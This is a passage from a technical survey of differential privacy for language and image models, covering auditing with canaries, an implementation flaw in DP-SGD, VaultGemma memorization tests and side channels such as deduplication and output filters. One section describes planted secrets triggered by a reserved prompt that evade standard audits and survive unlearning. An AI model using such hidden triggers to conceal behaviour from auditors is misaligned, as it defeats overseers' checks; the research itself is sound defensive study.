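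The largest differences appeared on a version of TOFU with four wordings of every answer. At ε = 8, some Llama-2-7b models leaked more than 80% of the genres, while others of similar usefulness leaked few. Repeating a run with the same settings changed the scores much less than changing the settings did. The spread between models grew with ε, model size and the amount of paraphrased data.

### Why this does not break the theorem

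For a noisy count, a smaller ε always means less leakage, because the developer can vary only the amount of noise. DP-SGD has several settings, and a developer can reach ε = 8 with a few steps and little noise or with many steps and more noise. The learning rate does not enter the privacy calculation, since multiplying a noisy gradient by a fixed number is post-processing. At a learning rate of zero, the model would leak nothing because it would never change, but the calculation would still give ε = 8.

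The proof also covers an attacker who sees every training step, and the settings determine how much an early step affects the finished model. The theorem only limits how much a model with ε = 8 can leak, and it allows any amount of leakage below that limit.

Hu and colleagues offer a second possible explanation, which is that a pair (ε, δ) fixes only one point on the curve that fully describes a training procedure's privacy guarantee. They simulated procedures with 150, 500 and 2,000 steps that all have ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶ but different ε at other values of δ. Nobody yet knows how much of the difference in leakage each explanation accounts for.

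In these experiments, the limit hardly applied to the secrets, because the privacy unit was one training example while each Enron secret appeared in 24 to 925 emails and an author's genre appeared on average in about 15 examples of the enlarged TOFU. At ε = 8, the group guarantee for 15 examples is useless. The stated ε may also be too low, because the training programs shuffled the data, while the privacy accounting assumes independent random sampling. Hu and colleagues answer that they study differences between models, not whether ε = 8 is safe. That is fair, but their results do not show how much leakage varies for a secret that occurs in a single example.

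Membership attacks on single records avoid the problem of repeated secrets. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of fine-tuning Pythia-1B, an open language model, on chat conversations at ε = 8. They brought the four to similar losses on held-out text, but the attack's AUC ranged from 0.62, when training adjusted only a learned prefix to the input, to 0.98, when it adjusted only the model's last layer.

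The highest of these figures is doubtful. In the same benchmark, the attack reached an AUC of 0.80 on one dataset at ε = 0.1. A correct guarantee with that ε would keep the expected AUC below about 0.55 if members had been chosen at random. Something else must have contributed, such as a difference between the two groups of records or an error in the training code. A simpler attack scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on all four chat models. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that leakage varies at a fixed ε, but does not establish exactly how much.

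### Tuning for usefulness and approving models by their ε

Guides to DP training recommend large batches, a high learning rate to go with them, and many steps, because these make a model more useful at a fixed ε. Hu and colleagues found that all three also increase memorization. For GPT-2 at ε = 4, doubling the learning rate raised the compression ratio about four times as much as doubling the batch size did, and doubling the number of steps raised it about three times as much. A developer who follows this advice can therefore get a more useful model that leaks more, with no change in the published ε.

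However, more useful models do not always leak more. Among models that had processed the same total number of examples, those trained with larger batches and fewer steps leaked less. A lower learning rate also reduced leakage when the developer compensated with proportionally more training. Hu and colleagues used these patterns to design a procedure for choosing among models that are useful enough. It consistently picked models that leaked less than the most useful one, without measuring their leakage.

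The variation also means that testing a single model isn't enough for a regulator to set a threshold for ε. Suppose the regulator tests a model with ε = 8, finds its leakage acceptable, and approves every model with an ε of 8 or less. A model with ε = 4 and a higher learning rate could still leak more than the tested model. For a reliable threshold, the regulator would have to find the training settings that cause the most leakage at each ε.

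A threshold based on a theorem does not have this weakness. If a random four-digit PIN appears in only one email and the email is the privacy unit, ε = 2 limits the chance of guessing the PIN in one try to about 0.07%, whatever the learning rate. A smaller ε lowers that limit. Researchers generally have no such theorem for measures like the compression ratio, so a regulator who cares about those measures has to test each model.

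### From correct guesses to a lower bound on ε

A privacy audit uses an attack's success to compute a lower bound on ε. In the traditional method, the auditor trains the model many times with a canary and many times without it. Suppose the attack outputs "member" for 300 of 1,000 models trained with the canary and 20 of 1,000 trained without it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is then 30% and the false-positive rate (FPR) is 2%. Since TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR when δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(0.30/0.02), or about 2.7. The auditor then lowers this bound to allow for sampling error.

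Training a large model 2,000 times is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows how to use many canaries in a single run instead. An audit with 1,000 canaries might go as follows.

1. Toss a coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. Train the model once on the real data and the selected canaries.
3. Calculate the model's loss on all 1,000 canaries.
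4. Guess that the 50 canaries with the lowest loss were in the training data and that the 50 with the highest loss were not. Make no guess about the other 900.
5. Compare the guesses with the coin tosses.

Suppose 90 of the 100 guesses are right. Under pure DP, the chance of guessing one coin toss correctly is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Steinke and colleagues proved that the total number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given number than if each guess were independently right with that maximum probability. At ε = 1 the maximum is 73%, and 90 or more correct guesses would occur in at most about 3 audits in 100,000. Repeating the calculation for larger values of ε shows that 90 correct guesses rule out any ε below about 1.6 with 95% confidence.

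This result would be strong evidence of an error behind a claimed ε of 1, but it is consistent with a claim of 4.

With only 55 correct guesses, the audit would establish nothing, because blind guessing does at least that well 18% of the time. Nor would this result show that the model is private, since the canaries may have been hard to memorize, or a different attack might succeed on the same model. The only evidence for an upper limit on leakage is the proof behind the claimed ε.

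The number of guesses also limits what an audit can find. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) note that even 100 correct guesses out of 100 establish only that ε is at least 2.99, with 99% confidence. An audit of this size could not disprove a claim of ε = 4 even if the model revealed every canary. To show that ε exceeds 8 at the same confidence, an auditor would need almost 14,000 guesses, all of them correct.

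*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) also points out that the one-run method's lower bound stays below the true ε for simple Gaussian noise, even with the best settings. The lower bound also depends on what the auditor can see. For an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4, Steinke and colleagues found a lower bound of 1.8 when the auditor saw the weights at every step. Panda and colleagues give about 1.3 as the best result for an auditor who sees only the final model.

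### Canaries that language models memorize

Panda and colleagues argue that canaries made of random tokens underestimate leakage, because extraction attacks find the text a model has memorized best, and random tokens are not the easiest text to memorize. Developers of language models have often used such canaries and concluded that their models memorize little. Panda and colleagues instead made canaries by adding a single unexpected token to ordinary text.

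Their most effective choice was a new token that appears only in the canaries. A language model has a separate set of weights for each token, and the weights for a token absent from earlier training change sharply when the model is trained on it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, a membership attack on new-token canaries identified 49.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% for random-token canaries. These models were trained without DP.

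Panda and colleagues then audited GPT-2 models trained with DP-SGD at ε = 4. Each audit used 1,000 canaries and 100 guesses, and the auditor saw only the final model's token probabilities. The table shows the lower bounds at 95% confidence, averaged over two datasets and two fine-tuning methods.

| Final token of the canary | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.09 |
| One that the model considers very unlikely | 0.23 |
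| One of the rarest in the training data | 0.49 |
| One that rarely follows the token before it | 0.54 |
| A new token used only in canaries | 0.97 |

The guarantee was the same in every row, so an auditor who used only random tokens would have found almost no leakage and could have concluded that the model was private when the test was just weak. Even the best of these bounds is far below 4, and the audits do not show whether the gap comes from weak attacks or from a proof that overestimates leakage.

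The audits also needed favourable conditions. In the main experiments, training used each canary about 100 times. When it used each only about once, with ε still at 4, the lower bound fell to zero. Many language models are trained on most of their text about once, so an audit of such a model can easily find no leakage for this reason alone. Poorly trained models were also harder to audit. Pythia-160M, which never learned its task properly, gave a lower bound of only 0.40.

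A new token is also an unnatural secret, because no customer's email contains a token that the model has never seen. The audit is still valid, since a DP guarantee covers every possible record, but it is weaker evidence of the risk to ordinary text. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) uses canaries closer to real data. A language model generated emails from an invented energy company, at a raised sampling temperature that made less probable words more likely to appear. At moderate temperatures, the emails read like real ones but contain unusual details.

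Mitchell and colleagues tested these canaries on a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, fine-tuned on Enron emails with so little noise that the proven μ was about 13,000, whereas ε = 8 corresponds to a μ of about 1.5. They treated leakage as worrying if an attack could identify at least 75% of members while wrongly flagging 25% of non-members. Only some of the new canaries revealed leakage above this level. None of the older kinds they tried did, so an auditor who relied on those would have passed a model with far too little noise.

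High-temperature canaries generally worked best for membership attacks, while moderate-temperature ones worked best when the attacker had to complete a canary from its opening. The best temperature also depended on how many weights fine-tuning could change. With few adjustable weights, the model memorized probable text more easily than improbable text. An audit with one type of canary can therefore miss leakage that another type would reveal.

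Better canaries also do not make the audited ε a good measure of extraction. Hu and colleagues audited their own models with Panda and colleagues' method, hoping that differences in the true ε would explain why some models leaked more secrets. The audited values varied between models but had almost no correlation with memorization of the real secrets (−0.13). They depended much more on how well each model had learned its task. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the audits were too weak to estimate the true ε or whether the true ε does not predict this kind of memorization.

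### An error that earlier audits missed

Audits are most valuable when they contradict a privacy claim. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that audits contradicted the claims of four published training methods, three of which use Opacus, Meta's library for DP training.

After DP-SGD adds noise to a sum of clipped gradients, many programs divide the result by the expected batch size, a step the usual proofs leave out. This is a problem because the expected batch size is proportional to the number of training examples, which changes under the add-or-remove rule. Dividing by a fixed number would be post-processing, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

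Suppose a training set grows from 1,000 examples to 1,001. The divisor rises by 0.1%, so the noise in each weight's update shrinks by 0.1%. Nobody could detect that from one weight, but an update to a model with 100 million weights contains 100 million noisy numbers, enough for an observer to estimate the noise level to within about 0.007% and tell the two datasets apart. This is easier with larger models and smaller datasets. Under the replace-one rule, the number of examples stays the same, so this leak doesn't occur.

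Wang and colleagues attacked single training steps of the four methods on standard image datasets. In each case, the measured leakage exceeded the limit guaranteed by the usual analysis. Using a divisor that does not depend on the private data avoids this problem. The tests used small datasets because a precise enough audit of a large one would take too many resources, so they do not show how much a typical large training run leaks.

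Earlier audits of DP-SGD had found no violation, but they tested a version without the division. Wang and colleagues first found the error in the mathematics and then designed audits to confirm it. An audit can prove a claim false only if it tests the program that developers run.

### False alarms and blind spots

An audit can also try to extract canaries instead of guessing which ones were in the training data. Extraction contradicts a claimed ε only if it succeeds more often than that ε allows for that kind of secret. At ε = 2, the limit for a yes/no diagnosis is 93%, so an attacker could recover it 90% of the time without contradicting the guarantee. For a random four-digit PIN, the limit for one guess is 0.07%, so a 1% success rate, over enough attempts to rule out luck, would disprove the claim.

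Che and colleagues found that predictable canaries can easily cause false alarms, because an auditor may count a correct guess as an extraction. They audited a version of Pythia-410m trained with DP at ε = 4, using canaries of varying predictability. Guesses made without the trained model were right 32% of the time for the more predictable canaries, but none of 39 guesses was right for canaries with more than about 9.1 bits of min-entropy. The audit extracted no canaries of either kind from the DP model itself.

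The opposite error, missing a real leak, is more serious. Loss-based audits test only how a model continues a text's own opening, so they can miss a text that the model would produce from a different prompt.

Che and colleagues tested this on two open language models with about 1.5 billion weights each. They trained the models to produce a planted text in response to one reserved prompt. The models reproduced the text verbatim at least 98% of the time when given that prompt, but never when given the text's own opening. The best standard membership audit detected only 8–23% of planted secrets that were one or two tokens long, at a false-positive rate of 5%. It detected 94–98% of 16-token secrets, because the model had also learned which tokens of the secret follow one another.

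LiRA, which compares the model with others trained for that comparison, detected the planted texts at every length. However, Che and colleagues also built a system that responded differently from an ordinary model only to the reserved prompt. Even LiRA did no better than chance on that system, although the system returned the text every time it was given the prompt.

Checks on unlearning failed in a similar way. Che and colleagues applied two unlearning methods until a standard test indicated that the models no longer reproduced the hidden text. The test result was correct for a second text, planted openly, which the models had mostly stopped producing. But the reserved prompt, which the test never tried, still produced the hidden text in 81–100% of attempts. To preserve the models' other abilities, the unlearning also trained them on the rest of the data, which still contained the reserved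 prompt followed by the hidden text.

When a developer audits its own training run in good faith, a falsely reassuring result is more likely to come from weak canaries or too few guesses than from the blind spots. The blind spots matter most to a customer who gets a finished model from a supplier it does not trust. Che and colleagues compared standard audits on leaks they had planted, and no audit caught every leak, so such a customer would also need evidence about the training data, the training code and the system that serves the model.

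## What released models trained with differential privacy show

To audit a training run, someone has to plant canaries before it starts, but people outside the company usually have only the finished model. The main public example of a language model trained with DP from the first step is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025. Anyone who accepts its licence can download the weights. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

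### How Google trained VaultGemma

According to the technical report *VaultGemma*, Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2 27B, an earlier open model. Training took 100,000 steps of DP-SGD with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. This came to 53 trillion tokens, so each sequence was used about four times on average. The noise in each step had a standard deviation of only 0.61 times the clipping length. The guarantee is still fairly strong because each sequence had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any given batch.

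The batches had to be very large because DP-SGD adds noise to every weight. With a billion weights, noise of 0.61 clipping lengths on each has a total length of about 19,000 clipping lengths. The clipped gradients of 518,000 sequences can add up to at most 518,000 clipping lengths, and in practice to much less, because they point in different directions. With a batch of 5,000, they could add up to at most 5,000, well below the noise. A larger model has more weights and so more total noise. Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, therefore advises developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without DP.

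The guarantee compares training on a sequence with training on a blank in its place. The number of sequences therefore stays the same, which rules out the leak that Wang and colleagues found in programs that divide by the expected batch size. The usual advice is to set δ far below one divided by the number of sequences. The data make up nearly 13 billion sequences, which puts δ slightly above that fraction, although this matters less with Gaussian noise.

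No larger open model with such a guarantee seems to have been released since VaultGemma. Google's model card, *vaultgemma-1b*, describes it as the largest only as of its release, and Google DeepMind's product page for *VaultGemma* still listed only the version with one billion weights in July 2026. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software used to train VaultGemma, reports that Google has internally fine-tuned models with several billion weights using DP, but the only DP pretraining run it mentions is VaultGemma's. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a conference talk by one of VaultGemma's developers, also dealt with protecting fine-tuning data.

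### Two tests on different kinds of text

Google ran the usual extraction test on about a million passages from VaultGemma's training data, spread evenly over the sources. The test prompts the model with 50 tokens from a passage and compares its output with the next 50. Google detected no exact matches and no matches within an edit distance of 10%. Every Gemma model trained without DP had reproduced a detectable share of the passages it was tested on.

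*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) used passages that a model is much more likely to memorize. They came from a public benchmark of 15,000 passages from The Pile. Each passage occurs at least five times in The Pile, and its first 50 tokens always have the same continuation. The benchmark excludes passages whose continuations repeat themselves or copy the prompt. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages remained.

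| Model | Exact match | Within 10% edits | Exact match in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | – |

When the continuation had to match for 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma still completed 4.3% of the passages, and Gemma 2 2B completed 7.8%.

Both results can be true because a per-sequence guarantee weakens with each additional sequence containing the same text. Google drew passages without regard to repetition, so most were probably rare, while Diwan and colleagues tested only repeated ones. In its announcement, Google also warns that the model can generally provide information that many training sequences contain.

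Still, the two results together limit how common passages like those in the benchmark can be in the training data. If VaultGemma completes 7.6% of such passages, a sample with 100 of them would probably have produced several matches. Finding none suggests that Google's million passages included at most about 40, or about 4 in 100,000. They could be that rare, particularly if Google had removed many duplicates, but only Google can check.

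Finding no matches in a million sequences also does not rule out memorization. For a simple random sample, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in a million, or about 38,000 of VaultGemma's training sequences.

### How many copies the guarantee can absorb

Five copies are too few to explain the second result, at least for text that nobody could guess. In one example from Diwan and colleagues, VaultGemma correctly completed a SHA-1 hash from its first half. A SHA-1 hash is a digital fingerprint of 40 characters, each with 16 possible values, so a blind guess at the missing 20 succeeds about once in 10²⁴ attempts.

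As with the PIN, each copy can multiply the limit on the chance of extraction by 7.39, but it also adds δ. For text this unpredictable, almost all of the limit comes from δ.

| Sequences that contain the text | Highest chance of extraction permitted |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00004% |
| 7 | 0.002% |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 11 | 6% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 13 | no useful limit |

At the same ε, a long random string that appears in five sequences is still very well protected, but a four-digit PIN that appears in five emails has almost no protection. If all the benchmark passages were as unpredictable as a hash, an extraction rate of 7.6% would require many of them to appear in a dozen or more training sequences. A single success in 14,460 attempts, such as the hash, could happen if the passage appeared in about seven sequences.

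Such numbers are easy to reach. Five is the minimum count in The Pile, and the rest of the web may hold many more copies. Because Google sampled some documents repeatedly, a text on just two web pages could end up in 14 sequences. The other likely explanation is that many of the passages are easier to guess than a hash.

### Weaknesses of the second test

VaultGemma's training data are not public, and the model card lists only broad categories, such as web documents and code. Diwan and colleagues therefore could not confirm whether their passages were in the data, or how often they appeared. The hash is convincing evidence that one passage was included, because a model could hardly produce it without having seen it. Most text is more predictable than a hash, so reproducing it is weaker evidence.

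The test also had no control passages that the model cannot have seen. Diwan and colleagues criticize Google's test because a good model can complete predictable text that was never in its training data. The same criticism applies to their own figure of 7.6%. The benchmark's filters remove repetitive passages but may leave in a standard licence or common code with one name changed. A control like the one Cooper and colleagues used for OLMo 2 would show how much of the 7.6% is memorization.

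The comparison with Gemma 2 2B is also imperfect. VaultGemma's exact-match rate is 30% lower than Gemma 2 2B's, but Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many weights, and larger models generally memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma, but its developers trained it on different data and with different methods. VaultGemma is also a weaker model overall, which would make it worse at completing predictable text even if DP had no effect on memorization.

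In a second experiment, Diwan and colleagues looked for personal details with prompts such as "Email address of Alice is". They sent 200 queries and confirmed by web search that two of the answers matched real people. One gave the full name, employer and email address of a council employee. As they acknowledge, this is weak evidence of memorization. A model that has learned common surnames and the usual form of a work email address can produce a real address by chance. The 1% success rate is also hard to interpret. The prompts combined six templates with ten first names, and greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the 200 queries could produce at most 60 different answers.

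### The cost on standard tests

The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size but was trained without DP, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
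| ARC-e (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-c (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that DP training now yields models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The table supports this for three or four of the tests, but GPT-2 is well ahead on HellaSwag and ARC-c. Its ARC-c score is even higher than Gemma 3's, which may mean that GPT-2 was tested with a different setup.

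VaultGemma falls furthest behind Gemma 3 in general knowledge, where it gets fewer than a third as many answers right. Not all of this gap is due to DP, since the two models also differ in training data and methods.

Developers who fine-tune VaultGemma on private data need to apply DP again, which can reduce accuracy, because the original guarantee covers only the pretraining data. Noor and colleagues tested this using the same settings for every model. VaultGemma's accuracy at sorting news articles into four topics fell from 89% with clipping alone to 48% with DP-SGD at ε = 5, while Gemma 2 2B's fell from 91% to 83%. VaultGemma may have lost more because it had less general knowledge to build on when noise limited what it could learn from the new data. The researchers did not tune the settings for VaultGemma under DP, so the result probably overstates the loss a careful developer would see.

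### Fewer correct facts

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how often such models write false statements in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. Software split the result into single claims, and another language model checked each claim against the real article. The score is the average percentage of claims that the real article supports.

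| Articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| 231 on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| 250 chosen at random | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma scored below both of the other Gemma models on every set. It easily beat GPT-2 on AI, but most of those topics did not exist when GPT-2 was trained. More surprisingly, it did only about as well as GPT-2 on science. Those Wikipedia articles were created after 2020, so they were probably in VaultGemma's training data and cannot have been in GPT-2's.

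Ramesh and colleagues think that DP training flattens a model's predictions, moving probability from the right answer to many wrong ones. They demonstrated this with a toy model that counts how often one word follows another in statements about who eats which food where. They made the counts private by adding random noise to each one, including those for word pairs that never occurred, and setting negative counts to zero.

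Suppose the data contain one statement about Ann, that she eats rice, and there are 24 other foods. At ε = 1, the noise has a typical size of 3, and about half of the other foods get a positive count. The counts for those 24 foods total 36 on average, while the count for rice averages about 2. Rice therefore gets only about 5% of the probability, and the model usually names a food that Ann was never recorded as eating. In the experiment, more noise produced more false statements.

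The evidence from full-sized models comes from fine-tuning, where DP can be the only difference between runs. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on Wikipedia articles newer than its original data. On the AI articles, its score rose from 32.9 to 37.7 without DP. With DP, it rose to 33.8 at ε = 16 and fell to 31.6 at ε = 8. The DP models also spread their probability over more candidate tokens. Knowledge from the original training was largely unaffected, so the noise seems to have kept the model from learning new facts but not to have erased old ones.

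Ordinary measures of quality can miss this loss. On the science articles, the model trained with DP often had a lower average perplexity than the one trained without it, but made fewer correct claims. Five computer science students who checked some of the AI texts by hand also found more errors in those from the model trained with DP. Among the better texts, they judged 43% of the claims correct at ε = 16, compared with 51% without DP.

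This explanation is plausible for VaultGemma but untested, since Ramesh and colleagues measured the flattening only in the toy model and in GPT-J. A simpler explanation for much of the difference may be that VaultGemma learned fewer facts, and a model without further training to admit ignorance will write something anyway. In both explanations, DP limits the influence of a rare fact just as it limits the influence of Adler's code.

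In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 900 times during training. That threshold is unlikely to hold for large training runs. The experiment used only 30 invented facts, whereas VaultGemma's training averaged the noise over half a million sequences at every step, and the model answers some trivia questions correctly at ε = 2.

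### Image generators trained with DP

The simplest way to train an image generator with DP is to run DP-SGD on a diffusion model from the start, with one image as the privacy unit. The noise makes this very inefficient for varied pictures. *From Easy to Hard++* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces FETA-Pro, a method that prepares the model with easier material.

1. Average random groups of private images and add noise. Train the diffusion model on these blurry averages, which convey rough shapes and colours.
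2. Calculate average texture and edge features of the private images and add noise. Train a second generator to produce images with those features, and train the diffusion model on its output.
3. Train the diffusion model on the private images themselves with DP-SGD.

Each stage uses part of the total ε. Training on the noisy averages uses no additional ε because it is post-processing.

Other methods start from a public model. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SAPF*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has about a billion weights. Earlier methods trained small additions to all of its attention layers, which relate regions of the image to each other and to the words of the prompt. Under DP this often ruined the model, because in some layers the noise was much larger than the gradient. DP-SAPF first measures, with noise, which groups of weights have the largest gradients on the private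 images, and then fine-tunes only those. The selection uses 0.17% of the privacy budget.

The table compares results on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how accurately a classifier trained only on generated images labels real photographs.

| Method | Starting point | FID, ε = 1 | FID, ε = 10 | Classifier accuracy, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD alone (DPDM) | no public data | 206.4 | 110.1 | 36.8% |
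| FETA-Pro | no public data | 120.4 | 69.0 | 47.0% |
| All attention layers (DP-LoRA) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 366.0 | 384.3 | 13.3% |
| DP-SAPF | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.1 | 26.6 | 74.6% |
| Private Evolution | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 66.9% |

Private Evolution has the best FID here without training on the private images. It generates images with the public model, uses a DP procedure to select those most similar to the private ones, and produces variations of them. The images look good, but a classifier trained on them learns less about the private categories than one trained on DP-SAPF's images.

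The best published FIDs for CIFAR-10 are lower still. In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues, whose own method applies DP only when generating images, listed FIDs of 7.87 at ε = 0.67 and 8.4 at ε = 10 for other methods. Private Evolution achieved the first with a different public model, so the choice of public model can matter more than a large change in ε.

These results depend on how closely the public images resemble the private ones. On retinal scans in four categories, DP-SAPF's images at ε = 10 gave a classifier accuracy of 46%, and Private Evolution's gave 26%, about the same as guessing. Stable Diffusion's training data may also include some of the "private" test photographs. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this and compare methods only within the same public model, which makes the ranking fairer, but the absolute scores may still overstate performance.

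How much the noise matters depends on what the images are for. On celebrity faces, FETA-Pro's FID rose from 7.0 without noise to 20.0 at ε = 10, a clear loss of visual quality. But a classifier trained on the images to tell men from women was right 95.2% of the time with the noise and 95.3% without it. So a hospital that wants to share images for training a simple classifier may lose little, while a company that wants realistic pictures loses much more.

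### What outsiders can check

Someone with only VaultGemma's weights cannot confirm that ε is 2, because ε describes the training procedure and not one finished model. If a programming error had made the noise too small, the weights would not plainly show it. The weights are enough, however, to prove that the model leaks a particular text.

A tester can tell whether a leak contradicts the guarantee only by knowing how many training sequences contained the text. For a long random string in a single sequence, the guarantee permits extraction about once in nine billion training runs, so one success would almost certainly expose an error. One success would not be such strong evidence if the string was in 20 sequences. Only Google can count the copies. It could repeat its test on passages grouped by their number of occurrences to find how many copies it takes for memorization to begin.

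Developers can plant repeated passages in a model's training data, as the developers of Apertus did. If a future model trained with DP included such passages, outsiders could measure how leakage grows with repetition without seeing the rest of the data. To measure the effect of DP itself, they would also need a second model with the same size, data and training settings but no clipping or noise. The published comparisons of VaultGemma don't include such a model, so they cannot separate the effect of DP on memorization or factual accuracy from the effects of other differences between the models.

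## What an end-to-end analysis of a whole system would have to cover

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 covers the steps from a finished set of training sequences to the trained weights. A complete system also includes the software that selects and prepares the data, and often a filter that checks the model's replies. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed that these other parts can leak private data even when the proof about training is correct.

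Their clearest example combines DP-SGD with deduplication, which developers might expect to work better together than either does alone. The researchers chose one CIFAR-10 image as the target and made 256 altered images, each designed to have a similarity of about 0.9 to the target but only about 0.81 to the other altered images. A standard deduplication program treats two images as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.9. It finds no duplicates among the 256 images alone and keeps them all, but when the target is included, it treats every altered image as a duplicate of the target and removes all 256.

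Two datasets that differed in one image before deduplication differ in 256 afterwards, but the ε of DP-SGD covers a difference of only one. The researchers gave the altered images wrong labels and a checkerboard pattern so that a classifier would memorize them easily. They then trained 128 classifiers, partly to test whether the altered images had remained after deduplication. If a classifier had not seen them, the target had probably been in the data.

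| ε according to the usual analysis | Measured lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

The proof for DP-SGD was still correct for the images that reached the training program, but it did not cover the step that chose them. By group privacy, ε = 1 for one image becomes ε = 256 for 256 images, so the theory allows even more leakage than the reported bound of 22. The exact figures are less certain than the direction of the effect, because counting right and wrong guesses over 128 models cannot establish a bound that high. The value presumably depends on assumptions about the distribution of the attack's scores.

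The attacker needs a copy of the target image and a way to add images to the training data. This is demanding, but anyone can add a page to the web, and a DP guarantee is supposed to hold for every dataset, including one with planted records. Against classifiers trained without DP, a single mislabelled copy was enough. When deduplication deleted every copy of a repeated image, the attack identified 98% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 4% for a similar attack without deduplication. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication because they consider leakage from repeated records a greater danger in practice.

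### How an output filter reveals the text it blocks

A filter that blocks exact copies of the training text misses near-copies and also reveals what it blocks. If the system prints a passage, that passage was not in the filter's index. An attacker can therefore choose a passage, write a prompt that would make almost any capable model print it, and see whether the system does.

Someone who knows the wording of Adler's email but not the code could test the ten possible first digits. The system would print all of them except 2, the correct one. Repeating this for each digit takes at most 40 attempts, compared with up to 10,000 for guessing the whole code.

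Training with DP does not prevent this, because the post-processing guarantee does not cover a filter that reads the original emails whenever the model answers. Adding Adler's email to the index changes the filter's response to 2893 from "allow" to "block" with certainty, so the filter cannot satisfy ε-DP for any finite ε.

Debenedetti and colleagues tried the attack on GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant with a filter of unknown design. They tested code from successive versions of tqdm, a popular open-source library. With its filter on, Copilot could print all the code added after October 2021, but not all the earlier code. They concluded that Copilot's training data collection had probably ended that month. The code was public, so the test harmed nobody.

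They also simulated a more harmful case with GPT-Neo, a family of open language models. They built a filter that blocked any 20-token sequence from the training data, and added 1,000 private server-access keys to the filter's index. Knowing only the standard header of a key file, they recovered about 90% of the keys, with roughly 340,000 queries per key. The models had not memorized the keys, which were not in their training data. Limiting queries would slow such an attack but would not stop the filter from leaking.

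Some security filters expose users' prompts in the same way. One defence for image classifiers stores every user's queries and rejects any new query that closely resembles an old one. By resubmitting images, Debenedetti and colleagues distinguished, without error, 1,000 images that simulated users had sent from 1,000 others.

### Collecting and filtering the data

The draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) presents a DP guarantee as a pyramid with ε and the privacy unit at the top. These depend on the layers below, which include correct algorithms, security, access control, assumptions about the attacker and how the organisation collects data. The final version (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) keeps this pyramid.

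To find the total privacy guarantee for a language model fine-tuned on a company's customer emails, an analyst needs to know how sensitive each step is to one unit of the original data. A step adds no privacy loss if it uses only public data or handles each unit separately by a fixed rule. Any other step needs its own analysis.

DP does not protect the stored emails themselves. Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee for that dataset. The company can reduce this risk only by controlling access and deleting data it no longer needs.

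A cap on the number of emails per customer can affect ε. If the company keeps each customer's ten latest emails, adding a new one from Adler pushes out an old one. If the privacy unit is one email, two units have changed, which roughly doubles ε. The cap doesn't increase ε if the unit is all of a customer's emails, because both changes then fall within Adler's unit.

A rule that drops every email shorter than 20 words also adds no privacy loss, because it decides about each email without looking at the others. A filter that removes unusual emails can add privacy loss, because what counts as unusual depends on the rest of the data. Debenedetti and colleagues showed this danger in federated learning, where several devices or organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. They tested a defence against sabotage that reduces the influence of participants whose contributions look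 alike. By joining with data similar to a target's and watching whether the model learned from it, they could tell with 85% accuracy whether the target was taking part. A strong attacker who could not exploit the defence's side effect reached 67.5%.

### Deduplication with a proof

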